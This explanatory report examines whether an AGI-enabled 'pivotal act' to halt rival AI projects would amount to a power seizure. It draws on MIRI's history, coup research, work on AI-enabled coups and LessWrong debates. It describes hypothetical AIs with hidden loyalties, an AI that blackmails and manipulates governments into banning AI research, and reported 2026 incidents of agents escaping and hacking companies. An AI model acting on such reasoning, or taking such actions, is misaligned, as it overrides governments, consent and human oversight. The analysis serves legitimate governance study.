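# Whether a pivotal act amounts to seizing control of the world

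## What is a pivotal act, and why was it proposed?

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action, usually one that needs a very capable AI, that removes the danger of someone else building a catastrophic AI. The idea comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. The first group to build a powerful AI that it can safely direct would use it to stop every other group from building an unsafe one. Critics object that a company or state that did this would be staging a coup against the world's governments. Defenders answer that the act forbids only one thing and does not otherwise interfere in politics.

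Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military and economic ones. An aligned AI reliably does what its operators intend, whether or not their intentions are good. A task AGI carries out limited jobs its operators give it and does not pursue goals of its own across the world. The acute risk period is the time when some project could destroy the world by building unaligned AGI.

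The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology or force large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else, and "singleton" for a world with one decision-making body at the top that no one can effectively oppose. A project could in principle hold a decisive strategic advantage and never create a singleton.

### The definition and how it changed

*Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, gives the broad definition of a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Arbital calls this a "guarded" definition, one that people should take care not to stretch, because researchers who find that their project matters less than they hoped may keep arguing that it is somehow relevant. For instance, someone who studies driverless cars and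 unemployment could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are worse at avoiding an AI arms race. Even if each of these claims were true, the study would still be one small input among a great many.

The entry illustrates the distinction with a deck of cards that the world keeps dealing from. Red aces stand for good superintelligences and black aces for fatal ones. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game would go on much as before. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either.

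Until late 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters, so an AI that wiped out humanity counted as much as one that saved it. This made it awkward to ask how hard a pivotal act would be, since destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. In November 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, rewrote the entry defining the term so that "pivotal act" meant only good events, and called the bad ones "existential catastrophes".

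The change made the terminology clearer, but it also made success part of the definition. Under the new wording, a group that stopped all its rivals and then ruled badly forever would not have carried out a pivotal act, even if it had seemed to at the time. The definition therefore can't settle whether a pivotal act amounts to seizing power. That depends on what the group does and what it could do next, whatever the result in a billion years.

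In conversation, people who work on AI risk usually use the term more narrowly. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AGI will be lethal, uses the narrow sense, in which a pivotal act prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. An AI that gave alignment researchers centuries of extra thinking time would satisfy the broad definition but not the narrow one, because it would stop nobody. Destroying every chip factory on Earth would stop everybody for a while, but it is a borderline case at best under the broad definition, because so much depends on what people do with the delay.

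From here on, this report uses "pivotal act" in the narrow sense of an action that stops rival AGI projects and so ends the acute risk period. This is the version in which one group imposes something on all the others.

### The standard examples

The examples vary a lot in how much force they involve. In one of Arbital's, an AI designs a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. The AI's operators use it to copy fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than ordinary life, or about 27 years of thinking per calendar day. The fifty could then work on alignment without a rival close behind. They might still fail, but the copying would change the odds of saving the world enough to count as pivotal in the broad sense.

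Another example, from the entry's list of things a task AGI might do, is preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, which fits the narrow meaning. According to the entry, "in the nice case" the prevention is only temporary and causes only acceptable collateral damage, which implies that there are less nice cases. Somewhat surprisingly, the entry lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, presumably because monitoring alone would leave the alignment problem unsolved.

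The best-known example is "burn all GPUs". Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips on which developers train and run large AI models. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines an AGI that builds microscopic machines to hunt down these chips. He offers this as a slight overestimate of the power an AGI would need to keep anyone else from destroying the world in the next six months or three years. He expressly does not propose it as a plan, because the machines would have to work in an extremely complicated open environment, which would make the AGI needlessly hard to align.

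Yudkowsky also gave a tactical reason for the choice. Every pivotal act he knew of fell outside the range of ideas the public would tolerate, so he picked one he could honestly say he did not advocate. As a result, much of the argument over pivotal acts has been about a placeholder. He did not describe the act he would prefer, and how closely it would resemble a coup depends largely on how long it would last and how much force it would take.

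### The argument from many projects

The argument begins with the number of groups that could build AGI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that no lead lasts, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. He didn't explain how he arrived at those figures, and they are best read as a rough guess. The premise that leads don't last looks sound, at least for the front of the field. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), a survey of the week's AI news, reported in November that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one capability index and trailed it by three points on another.

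On Yudkowsky's account, an unaligned AGI above a certain level of ability kills everyone, so nobody is left to learn from the failure as engineers normally would. It is therefore not enough for most projects to be careful. If, purely for illustration, six projects each build an AGI with an independent 10% risk of disaster, the chance that all six avoid disaster is 0.9^6, or about 53%.

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that restraint by the big players, whether they agreed to it or governments imposed it, would only delay the deadline, because actors with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power become able to build AGI over time. Removing the deadline would require a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software across the whole Earth, and he saw no sign that one was coming. On this view, persuasion and regulation may do some good, but they come too late.

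A careful project cannot get out of this by building something modest and safe. If it does, a less careful competitor builds the dangerous system six months later. So the first careful project has to use its AGI to stop the rest, and has to do so while the number of groups with AGI is still very small. (Yudkowsky adds that no AI weak enough to be harmless could do the job.)

MIRI (2017) had earlier set out much the same reasoning in reverse, starting from a good long-run future and asking at each step what would most likely have come before it. Such a future would have to follow a stable period in which people could work out what they want, because anyone who makes irreversible decisions in a hurry is likely to get them catastrophically wrong. Before the stable period, somebody would have to end the acute risk period. MIRI thought the most likely means was a technology developed with a task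 AGI, which would automate a fairly small set of jobs in science and engineering and have only the abilities it needed for the job. Some readers took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean an AGI with the minimum of alignment work. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* corrected them, explaining that the minimum applied to abilities, because each extra ability is one more thing that can go wrong.

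MIRI also described the kind of project it would trust with a pivotal act. The project would have tight security, private research, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, and a long enough lead over competitors to spend real time on safety. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all these conditions.

This is probably the most helpful version for defenders of the pivotal act, since the act is meant to put off the big decisions about the future until people can make them calmly. But it also brings out a tension, because the act is necessary because rivals are close behind, yet feasible only if they are far enough behind for the careful project to finish its safety work. A gap of three points on an index suggests that rivals are close, which makes it less likely that the project has enough time.

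Other people who work on AI risk doubt that a single decisive act is needed. They argue that a nuclear power station is safe mainly because of many layers of ordinary precautions, and that commercial incentives might likewise pull developers towards alignment gradually, without any single pivotal event. Defenders of pivotal acts reply that AGI is too new for the record of older technologies to be much of a guide, and that many helpful measures together may never end the danger.

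The disagreement depends largely on whether failures will arrive early and small enough to learn from. Some already have. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet and by July were hacking other companies. Everyone survived, and the developers and outside investigators could study what had happened, which is how the layered approach should work. But Yudkowsky had already argued in *AGI Ruin* that some problems will first appear only in systems powerful enough to be fatal, and that a fix that works at a lower level of capability may fail at a higher one. The 2026 incidents involved weaker systems, so they cannot settle whether he is right.

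### MIRI's changing plans

The pivotal act was central to MIRI's thinking for only part of the organisation's history. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, has divided that history into four phases. This is an unofficial reconstruction with approximate dates, but MIRI's own documents support most of it.

In the first phase, from about 2000 to 2004, the plan was to build a self-improving AI as quickly as possible and let it work out what was good. Yudkowsky then came to think that greater intelligence does not bring better morals. According to the commenter, from about 2004 MIRI wanted to develop the theory needed to build humane values into an AI from the start. That AI would improve itself until it had a decisive strategic advantage, become a singleton and reshape the world for the better.

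The idea of a pivotal act became prominent around 2016. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, had shown that developers might reach AGI by something close to brute force, without much insight into how thinking works. That left too little time to solve alignment to the standard anyone would want before giving an AI control of the whole future. The plan therefore became to build a limited AGI that would operate under tight control and perform one pivotal act. People still disagree about whether any such plan amounted to taking over the world.

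The 2017 document fits the third phase closely, but the commenter's summary needs one correction. According to *Two clarifications*, the chain of steps described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and MIRI was not itself trying to develop AGI. The summary therefore better describes what MIRI hoped some project would do than what its own staff were doing, which was mostly alignment research.

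In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The commenter dates MIRI's turn to public outreach to about 2021, but MIRI says it changed strategy in 2023, after about two years of looking for a better plan. Since then its main aim has been an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI's leaders said they changed position because they had less hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and because the public and politicians had been more receptive to warnings than they had expected. Neither reason concerns legitimacy. MIRI had preferred a solution that used AI because a worldwide agreement looked so hard to get, and it switched when the odds seemed to shift. A company more confident in its own alignment work could accept everything in the 2022 argument and still conclude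 that it ought to act.

By 2024 MIRI was describing its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI (2025) reported that Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI also reported that members of a governance team had drafted an international agreement to go with the campaign.

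MIRI has not softened its position in 2026. It now says that its efforts failed to prevent the current emergency, and that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until the alignment problem is solved. In November it launched a public campaign, *Do not accept*, against the companies racing to build superintelligence. On LessWrong, *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) quotes MIRI's chief executive as saying that the public "never agreed to the risks". Critics of the pivotal act make much the same complaint about consent.

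The halt that MIRI wants has much in common with the older plan. It too would have to bind every project on Earth, since one exception could be fatal, but governments would enforce it and would not need an AGI to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people would use the time to make human beings much more intelligent and leave alignment to these enhanced humans. Arbital also lists such enhancement as a potential pivotal act, in the broad sense of the term.

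## What would count as seizing control of the world?

A pivotal act does not fit the fairly exact definition of a coup that political scientists use, although some critics call it one. The reasons it does not fit have little to do with whether anyone has taken control.

### Coups as political scientists count them

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compares fourteen earlier studies, which mostly agreed that a coup targets the state's leader but differed over who can stage one and by what means. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting chief executive. The definition doesn't require deaths, and most attempts are bloodless. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 held power for only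 three, so their attempt counts as a failure. The seven-day rule is still in use. After a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne recorded it provisionally and promised to code the outcome within a week.

Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup leaves out many events in which somebody clearly gained power by force or pressure. In 1959 the Argentine military made President Frondizi's cabinet resign, but this doesn't count because Frondizi stayed in office. In December 1964 South Vietnamese military leaders dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested politicians, but they did not try to remove the president. Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria in 1962 by a vote of the assembly, then dissolved parliament and ruled by decree. His case is excluded because the sitting leader was the one grabbing power. Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979, which doesn't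 count because the main force came from abroad.

On these criteria, a company that used an AGI to destroy the world's AI chips overnight would not have staged a coup in any country. Every president and prime minister would still be in office the next morning, and the company's staff belong to no state apparatus. A government that did the same thing would not have staged a coup either, because it would be acting mostly against foreign countries, like Tanzania in 1979.

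Under looser definitions of a coup, a company might qualify as a plotter. Some older studies accepted mercenaries or any organised faction, and the Cline Center at the University of Illinois includes rebels in its count of coups. But a pivotal act may still not fit, because the Cline Center also records what became of the deposed leader, and such an act may depose nobody.

This gives defenders of pivotal acts little support. Powell and Thyne wanted a rule for counting events consistently, and they stress that the cases they excluded are errors only by that rule. Ugandans in 1979 were under the control of whoever had just beaten Amin's army, however the event is classified.

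One of their choices is worth keeping, though. They rejected an alternative rule, under which a coup succeeds if the plotters install a government they have chosen, because plotters may want to change the system without ruling it themselves, as in Mauritania in 2005. Nobody can check plotters' motives, since coup leaders almost always talk of democracy and freedom. A test for pivotal acts has the same problem, because every actor will say it only wants to prevent a catastrophe. It is safer to look at what the actor does and can do.

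### Coups with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) covers a broader risk, that a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. It includes the slow kind of takeover that Powell and Thyne leave out, in which a head of state removes the checks on his power one at a time. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, but it is hard to name the day it became so. A pivotal act could also turn into a gradual takeover if the actor began by stopping AI projects and kept finding more things it needed to stop.

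Davidson and his co-authors start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders, and workers to turn up. In the interview, Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed. Advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people, and the report describes three ways in which that makes a coup more likely.

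AI systems could be openly loyal to a single leader. A president might insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. In a crisis, the army might deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the president, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. He would not need to control all of them to seize power. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both succeeded because the rest of the army did not step in.

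The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might order its AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. Those systems would build it into the generation after that, and so on, until systems with this loyalty were running weapons. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought this would be very hard to do unnoticed with the systems that existed then, but they expected it to get much easier once AI did most of the research.

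Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at designing weapons, hacking and planning. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds an early sign of this in Anthropic's decision to let the defenders of critical systems be the first to use Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The post calls this a useful precedent, but adds that it left a handful of private people deciding who could have a strategically important technology.

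Exclusive access matters most here because a pivotal act almost certainly needs it. If other projects had equally good AI, they could probably defend themselves. Davidson and colleagues also come close to describing the act itself. Their list of ways a country with superintelligence might come to dominate the world begins with preventing other countries from developing powerful AI, though they don't claim that this always leads to domination. Among the motives that might lead someone to seize power, they include the belief that holding back would end in a global catastrophe, so a good motive doesn't distinguish a pivotal act from the seizures of power they fear.

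An aligned AI will not prevent a coup either, since its operators may intend one. Davidson and colleagues say that the risk exists whether or not anyone solves alignment. If developers succeed, a few people could align AI systems to themselves and use them to take over. If developers fail without noticing, the same people might attempt the coup anyway and hold power for a while, until the AI systems took it from them. They would be deterred only if the AI were obviously misaligned.

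When Daniel Filan interviewed Davidson for AXRP, he suggested that alignment research would seem to make the problem worse, because in the simplest case, where a president controls a robot army, alignment is the technology that makes the coup possible. Davidson mostly disagreed, because a president needs only to believe, perhaps wrongly, that the robots are loyal. He conceded that the risk would rise if everyone came to know that alignment had been solved. This concession matters for a pivotal act because the plan requires an actor who is justifiably confident in its AI, and that confidence removes one of the few things that might make somebody hesitate before seizing power.

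### Two ideas of control

So far "control" has had no definition of its own, and two well-known accounts of power lead to different verdicts.

The sociologist Max Weber, in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, described the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Other people may use force only as far as the state allows. On this view, someone seizes control of a country by successfully claiming that monopoly. A company that destroyed every AI chip and then did nothing else would have briefly violated many governments' monopolies without acquiring one, because police, courts and armies would still answer to the same people. The answer would change if the company went on to decide when governments could use force to protect their own laboratories, because it would then be claiming part of the monopoly.

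Weber's account is awkward here because it requires an actor's claim to legitimacy to succeed. A force that everyone obeys but nobody accepts as rightful doesn't quite fit, yet it would be odd to conclude for that reason that it hadn't seized control.

*Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, in which one person has dominating power over another to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". Philosophers in this tradition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) discusses in its entry on domination, hold that someone who can interfere with our choices makes us less free even if they choose not to. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave's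 comfort depends entirely on the master's mood. The master's conscience doesn't help, because the slave has no control over it.

On this account, the company might dominate the world even if it never acted again, as long as nobody else could restrain it. Weber's account would not count this as domination.

Pettit's definition may be too broad, however. A mugger has the capacity to interfere with anyone who walks by. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that if this capacity is enough for domination, the idea is far too broad to capture domination as a social fact. If domination requires an actual mugging, the theory loses what made it distinctive and becomes a theory about interference. The same difficulty comes up between countries. Any state with long-range nuclear missiles could already destroy another country's chip factories, but few people would say that it therefore controls that country.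 Philosophers still disagree about whether having a certain kind of power is enough for domination or whether somebody has to use or abuse it.

Neither account is enough on its own to decide the case, because Weber's better identifies the moment when someone takes over, while Pettit's better describes what it is like for everyone else afterwards.

### Five tests

The tests in the rest of this report draw on both accounts and on the work on coups. Override and consent bear mainly on whether anyone has *seized* something, while scope, duration and accountability bear mainly on whether they have *control*. Either can happen without the other. An air force that bombs one foreign weapons plant and leaves has seized the initiative by force but doesn't control the country. Davidson and colleagues mention the reverse case but exclude it from their analysis. In that case, an AI company grows until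 it owns most of a nation's resources and becomes its government in practice, perhaps without ever breaking the law.

Override means defeating governments' decisions by force, an idea that comes from Weber. If a government licenses a mine and a neighbouring country's army blows it up, the neighbour has overridden that decision, but it would not have done so by persuading the government to withdraw the licence. Sabotage and hacking count as force here, since a pivotal act might not involve any shooting.

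Scope is how much of life the act settles. A ban on one pesticide settles very little, while a military governor who runs the courts, the schools and the newspapers settles nearly everything. Pettit's definition allows for this, because it refers to interference in "certain choices", which may be many or few. Geography doesn't need a separate test, because a pivotal act has to reach every country to work. The remaining question is how much it decides in each one.

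Duration is about whether the control gained through the act ever ends. A curfew with a fixed last day ends by itself, but one that lasts "until order returns" continues for as long as the general who judges order wants. A seven-day threshold is sensible for counting coups but doesn't help here. Davidson and colleagues worry about rulers who could use AI to preserve their goals far into the future. They point out that outsiders might still end the rule of someone who controlled a single state, whereas someone with complete global dominance would have no outsiders to fear.

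An actor is accountable if someone can stop or punish them. A warlord whose militia is the only armed force in the valley is unaccountable, unlike a police chief whom a court can jail for beating prisoners. Good character and sincere promises don't make an actor accountable, just as the kind master in Pettit's example still has unchecked power over his slave.

Consent means that those bound by the act agreed to it, as a country agrees to a fishing quota by signing a treaty. There is no consent if a stronger neighbour imposes the same quota by sinking boats that exceed it.

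How people behave after a pivotal act is poor evidence of whether they consented to it. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, describes how plotters call the senior commanders together and announce that everyone in the room already supports the coup. Nobody objects, because each officer thinks the others may really have agreed, and the silence convinces them all that the coup has support. Governments might likewise accept a pivotal act because each saw no one else resisting and supposed that resistance was hopeless.

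None of the tests has a pass mark, and an act can do badly on one and well on another.

### A junta and a vaccine mandate

The first case is a military junta. Soldiers arrest the president, close parliament and rule by decree, directly overriding the government. They now decide almost everything, from taxes to what the radio may broadcast, and have set no date for leaving. Nobody voted for them, and the cheering crowds don't show consent, because people could not have safely said no.

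The junta is largely unaccountable, though perhaps not completely. No court can try the generals, but they still need the soldiers, civil servants and workers who keep the country running, and these people can make it ungovernable, as in Ghana. Davidson and colleagues expect advanced AI to remove this weak check. The junta has clearly seized control, but only of one country, and it would need something more to control the world.

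Suppose a parliament requires every adult by law to be vaccinated against a dangerous disease and fines those who refuse. The law coerces people, but it doesn't override any government's decision, because it *is* the government's decision. If coercion were enough to fail the test, every tax would be a seizure of power. The law settles one medical question, though an intimate one. Parliament can repeal it, judges may be able to strike it down, and voters can remove the members who supported it.

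It is hard to say what counts as consent. Someone who voted against the governing party and doesn't want a vaccine the law requires never agreed to have it. But she has a vote, a representative and a chance to reverse the result, and most people think this is enough to make the law binding on her despite her objection. Foreign residents may not have these. So consent to a procedure can stand in for consent to each decision, but only for people who have some part in the procedure. When a single company or state acts on the whole world, most of the people it binds have no part in choosing who acts or how.

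Finally, suppose parliament votes the mandate down and a drug company imposes it anyway, with the same vaccine and fines, using its own armed guards. The scope hasn't changed, but the company has overridden parliament, voters can't remove its directors, and the people it vaccinates never had a say. Most people would object to this even if the vaccine worked.

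## Can an act with one narrow aim avoid being a seizure of power?

Stopping AGI projects would interfere directly with very few people, because only some companies and governments are trying to build AGI, whereas a company that vaccinated everyone by force would interfere with every person on Earth. Defenders of pivotal acts base much of their case on this difference in scope.

### The minimalist defence

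The defence is strongest when the actor uses the least power that will stop rival AGI projects and forbids rivals only from building AGI. Presidents, parliaments and courts go on deciding about taxes, schools and wars. The actor takes no position on how people should live or what the distant future should look like. People around MIRI call this not leaving your fingerprints on the future, and they want no single company, nation or generation to leave its mark.

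On this view, doing nothing would not be neutral either. If the careful project holds back and a careless one builds an unaligned AGI, everyone dies without having been consulted, and no political choices remain. Under a ban on AGI, people could still argue over political questions. Anyone who accepts the danger therefore has to compare the act with human extinction as well as with ordinary politics.

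The task AGI that MIRI came to prefer suits this modest aim. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, it is given only orders that it can finish with limited effort. If its operators ask it to paint one car pink, it paints the car and stops, whereas a badly designed AI might go on making pink cars forever. It can check with its operators before and during the job. It also leaves long-range planning to them, so they choose a short task that they think will help in the long run.

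MIRI's earlier plan had no such limits. It was to reshape the world with an AI that had humane values (a "Friendly AI"). Yudkowsky proposed that this AI act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Arbital uses Bostrom's word "Sovereign" for this kind of AI, which pursues long-term goals on its own.

A Sovereign could hardly avoid interfering in politics. In an old LessWrong discussion of CEV, one participant doubted that many existing government institutions would count as legitimate by its standards, and expected factory farming to end. When another asked whether most people would object, the reply was that "whether most existing humans would be opposed is not a criterion of Friendliness". Such an AI would decide nearly everything, however good its judgement, so a ban on one activity is a much smaller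 exercise of power.

The narrower plan leaves more decisions for later, though, so it depends more on the character of a few people. The makers of a Sovereign are tempted to misuse it mainly while they are building it, because it takes no orders once it is running. A task AGI goes on taking orders, so its operators face what Arbital calls "ongoing moral hazard". In *Moral hazards in AGI development* (2016), Yudkowsky gave the example of developers who declare themselves God-Emperors. He wanted the first, limited AI to be replaced eventually by one that nobody commands, partly to shorten people's exposure to this temptation. He also warned that anyone who oversees the developers could give in to the same temptation.

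Yudkowsky's *Minimality principle* (2017) says that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing later AGIs from destroying the world. By "least dangerous" he meant the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, and he explicitly did not mean the plan with the fewest risky-looking physical actions. For instance, he would prefer an AI that normally searches for solutions within one field and searches across all fields only rarely, in full view of its programmers.

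A plan could be minimal in this sense and still be politically drastic. Wrecking chip factories takes engineering, while winning over dozens of governments takes an AI that is very good at predicting and influencing people, an ability a cautious designer might well want to leave out. Arbital lists a type of task AGI that would understand the physical world well enough to invent nanotechnology but would hardly model human minds at all. Such an AI might be safer to build, but it would be much better at sabotage than at diplomacy. The operators would therefore have to make a separate political commitment to use the least power, because the engineering principle doesn't require it and may conflict with it. Yudkowsky does not draw this conclusion himself.

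### Acts that leave nobody in charge

Some defenders go further and argue that a pivotal act need not put anyone in control. Johannes Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complained that people hear the term and imagine a dystopian takeover by AGI. He pointed out that the definition concerns only the result. If he could prevent a misaligned AGI by eating ten bananas in a minute, that would be a pivotal act, and so would founding a global institution that regulated AI effectively.

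His main example is an article that spreads very easily and gives every reader such a good understanding of alignment that they could hardly build a misaligned AGI by accident. The author needs only an internet connection. Afterwards there is no central authority, because the knowledge that prevents the disaster is spread among all the readers.

The example shows that a pivotal act does not logically require a ruler, but it depends on generous assumptions. In the comments, Mayer agreed that the article would have to reach everyone who might build such an AI, now and in the future, and that none of them could want to build a misaligned one on purpose. He thought that if some did, the article might still work by creating enough support for effective regulation. Regulators would then have to stop those people, which would take considerable power.

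Mayer acknowledged in the rest of the post that preventing every misaligned AGI takes "a lot of control over the world", and that in this sense it is necessary to take over the world "at least to a certain extent". He told people who prefer regulation that a successful regulator would need a great deal of control too. He seems right that the alternatives to a pivotal act also involve power, but that does not make them all equivalent, because governments can agree to a regulator and can abolish it.

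An act can also override people without leaving anyone in charge. One commenter imagined an AI that realises it is not well aligned and, before shutting itself down, blackmails and manipulates the major governments into banning AI research. The AI leaves no ruler behind, but the governments did not freely choose the ban. Even Mayer's article raises a version of this worry. It is ordinary persuasion if readers can weigh its arguments and reject them, but if nobody who reads it can help being convinced, it is less clear that they have consented to anything.

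In *We should think about the pivotal act again*, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory tries to design a pivotal act that avoids seizing power. He calls the usual version "social, not technical" and "suppressive", because people would rebuild their chips unless someone forcibly stopped them. His alternative is a "gentle foom" ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities), in which an aligned superintelligence would show what it can do, warn everyone of the danger, harm nobody and then switch itself off. People would decide for themselves whether to regulate AI.

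This does much better on consent, but defenders of the standard act can reply that people who are free to choose may keep building, which would prolong the acute risk period. Barten accepts that risk. Yudkowsky's argument from many projects does not allow for it, because a single project that ignored the warning would be enough to cause catastrophe. To be more certain of working, an act has to depend less on other people's agreement.

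### Taking over the world, or enforcing one policy?

LessWrong users argued about this at length in the comments on a post by Richard Ngo (2024), *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. One commenter objected to the claim that MIRI had planned to take over the world. As this commenter understood it, MIRI wanted a safe, controllable AI just powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a more dangerous one.

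A critic answered that any plan of this form is "incredibly power-grabbing by normal standards", and explained how it would escalate. A private group would begin by destroying other people's property, which is terrorism. Its own government would then try to make the group hand over the systems it was using. If the group refused, it would be fighting its own state, which the critic called insurrection. The critic admitted that being able to enforce your will on every government falls a bit short of trying to take over the world, but thought it "pretty world-takeover-adjacent".

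This is a serious objection to the minimalist defence because it doesn't depend on bad motives or a wish to rule. Even if the group's aim stays as narrow as it was on the first day, the group has to defeat anyone who could stop it, and a government can usually stop a company. The argument applies most directly to private actors. A state that carried out the act would confront other states, not its own police.

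Another participant thought that, in practice, the actor would need to block all AI projects and maintain "military supremacy" so that it could keep blocking them. It would use coercion and trade to get governments to help, or at least not to interfere. The participant compared this to a feudal arrangement with a minimal central power, and thought it would not require replacing any government.

One defender called this "a very very non-central case" of taking over the world, if it was one at all. The defender argued that people who hear "taking over the world" expect somebody to replace governments, make the laws and become dictator, which is very different from coercing governments into a single policy. Earlier in the discussion, a defender had also distinguished between having the power to take over and using it, which is the subject of the next section.

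The defender has a point about ordinary language, since anyone told only that "MIRI planned to take over the world" would probably imagine something much worse than a ban on AGI. But the feudal comparison helps the defence less than it might seem to, because medieval kings often left most of daily life to local lords and were still kings. A country that runs its own schools and courts but obeys a foreign power on one matter, because it would lose a war, keeps most of its self-government but is not fully independent. "Takeover" therefore exaggerates how much the actor would control, though describing the act as "one policy" understates the coercion involved.

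### Designing the act and carrying it out

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the critics were blaming the wrong people. He agreed that a private group would be grabbing power if it deployed such a system on its own. But he argued that somebody who urges the US government or an AI company to do it gains almost no power by giving that advice. He had only seen MIRI openly discuss what the holder of a powerful AI ought to do with it.

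One defender compared MIRI to people who design a blueprint for a government agency that they don't expect to run. Another suggested the analogy of a blacksmith who makes a sword for a customer planning to kill the king. The blacksmith may be wrong to sell the sword, but isn't trying to gain power by doing so.

The critics doubted that MIRI would have handed an aligned AGI over to anyone else. Yudkowsky thought that governments were incompetent and AI companies reckless, so they could not see whom he would have trusted with it apart from MIRI or people it had picked. Habryka was confident that Yudkowsky would have insisted on clear public commitments about what the AI was for, and on a design that did not let its builders simply take over the world. He compared relying on MIRI's earliest plans to predicting a president's policies from a high-school essay.

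One critic replied that Yudkowsky had never disowned most of what he wrote after 2004, and pointed to a video posted in 2011 in which he says that MIRI's predecessor existed to build a friendly AI: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The critic was not much reassured that MIRI might not mind who switched the AI on, provided it had the right values. To an outsider, the critic said, this would sound like communists who don't care who builds the AI as long as it follows Marxist doctrine. The critic did grant that CEV was a good-faith attempt to serve everyone, and that giving it power would be less self-serving than keeping that power.

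Wei Dai, who had been arguing against MIRI's plans since 2004, reopened the dispute in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), arguing that the organisation's plan of around 2013 was a bad one even if alignment had turned out to be fairly easy. In Dai's view, a small team could not have found every hidden safety problem and would have been building disputed philosophy into the AI. Dai also argued that most of the world would not have trusted the team if people had known about the plan, so the team would have had to break widely held ethical rules.

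Wei Dai originally wrote that the Friendly AI in this plan was meant to "take over the world" to reduce the risks to humanity's existence. After discussions with Habryka and Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, he changed the wording to "a world-altering Friendly AI" and recorded the edit in a footnote. But his list of objections still includes the point that, if the plan had otherwise worked, a small group would at some point have held world-altering or world-destroying power.

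Taylor supplied some evidence for his account of the plan. She found a passage saying that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI itself, or at least an equivalent group, creating Friendly AI. She also argued that with task AGI and pivotal acts, MIRI had "at the very least" been advising others to think seriously about using aligned AI to take over the world. She remembered suggesting at MIRI that an AI might simply earn billions of dollars, and being told that a pivotal act had to be much bigger.

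Habryka disagreed. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and remembered their plan as making technical progress, building a research field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. He knew less about the four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential. None of Arbital's examples of pivotal acts sounded to him like taking over the world. He saw a "huge enormous gulf" between attempting a takeover and advising whoever was going to build powerful AI anyway, ideally someone with as much legitimacy as possible.

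When he pressed Taylor, she turned out not to think it was clear that MIRI had meant to carry out the act itself. Habryka couldn't confidently rule it out, but he objected to people treating it as common knowledge. Wei Dai guessed that different people at MIRI had wanted different things, and that Yudkowsky was the keenest to be personally involved in building a world-altering AI. That guess seems the most plausible reading. MIRI clearly meant to build the AI in its early years. Its intentions during the task AGI period are uncertain, and it now campaigns for governments to stop everyone from building such an AI.

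The dispute matters for MIRI's reputation, but it doesn't settle much about the act. A general who stages a coup using someone else's manual has still staged a coup, even if the manual's author never holds office. Habryka's distinction shows that someone can propose a pivotal act without trying to gain power, but it leaves open whether the person who carries out the act has seized power.

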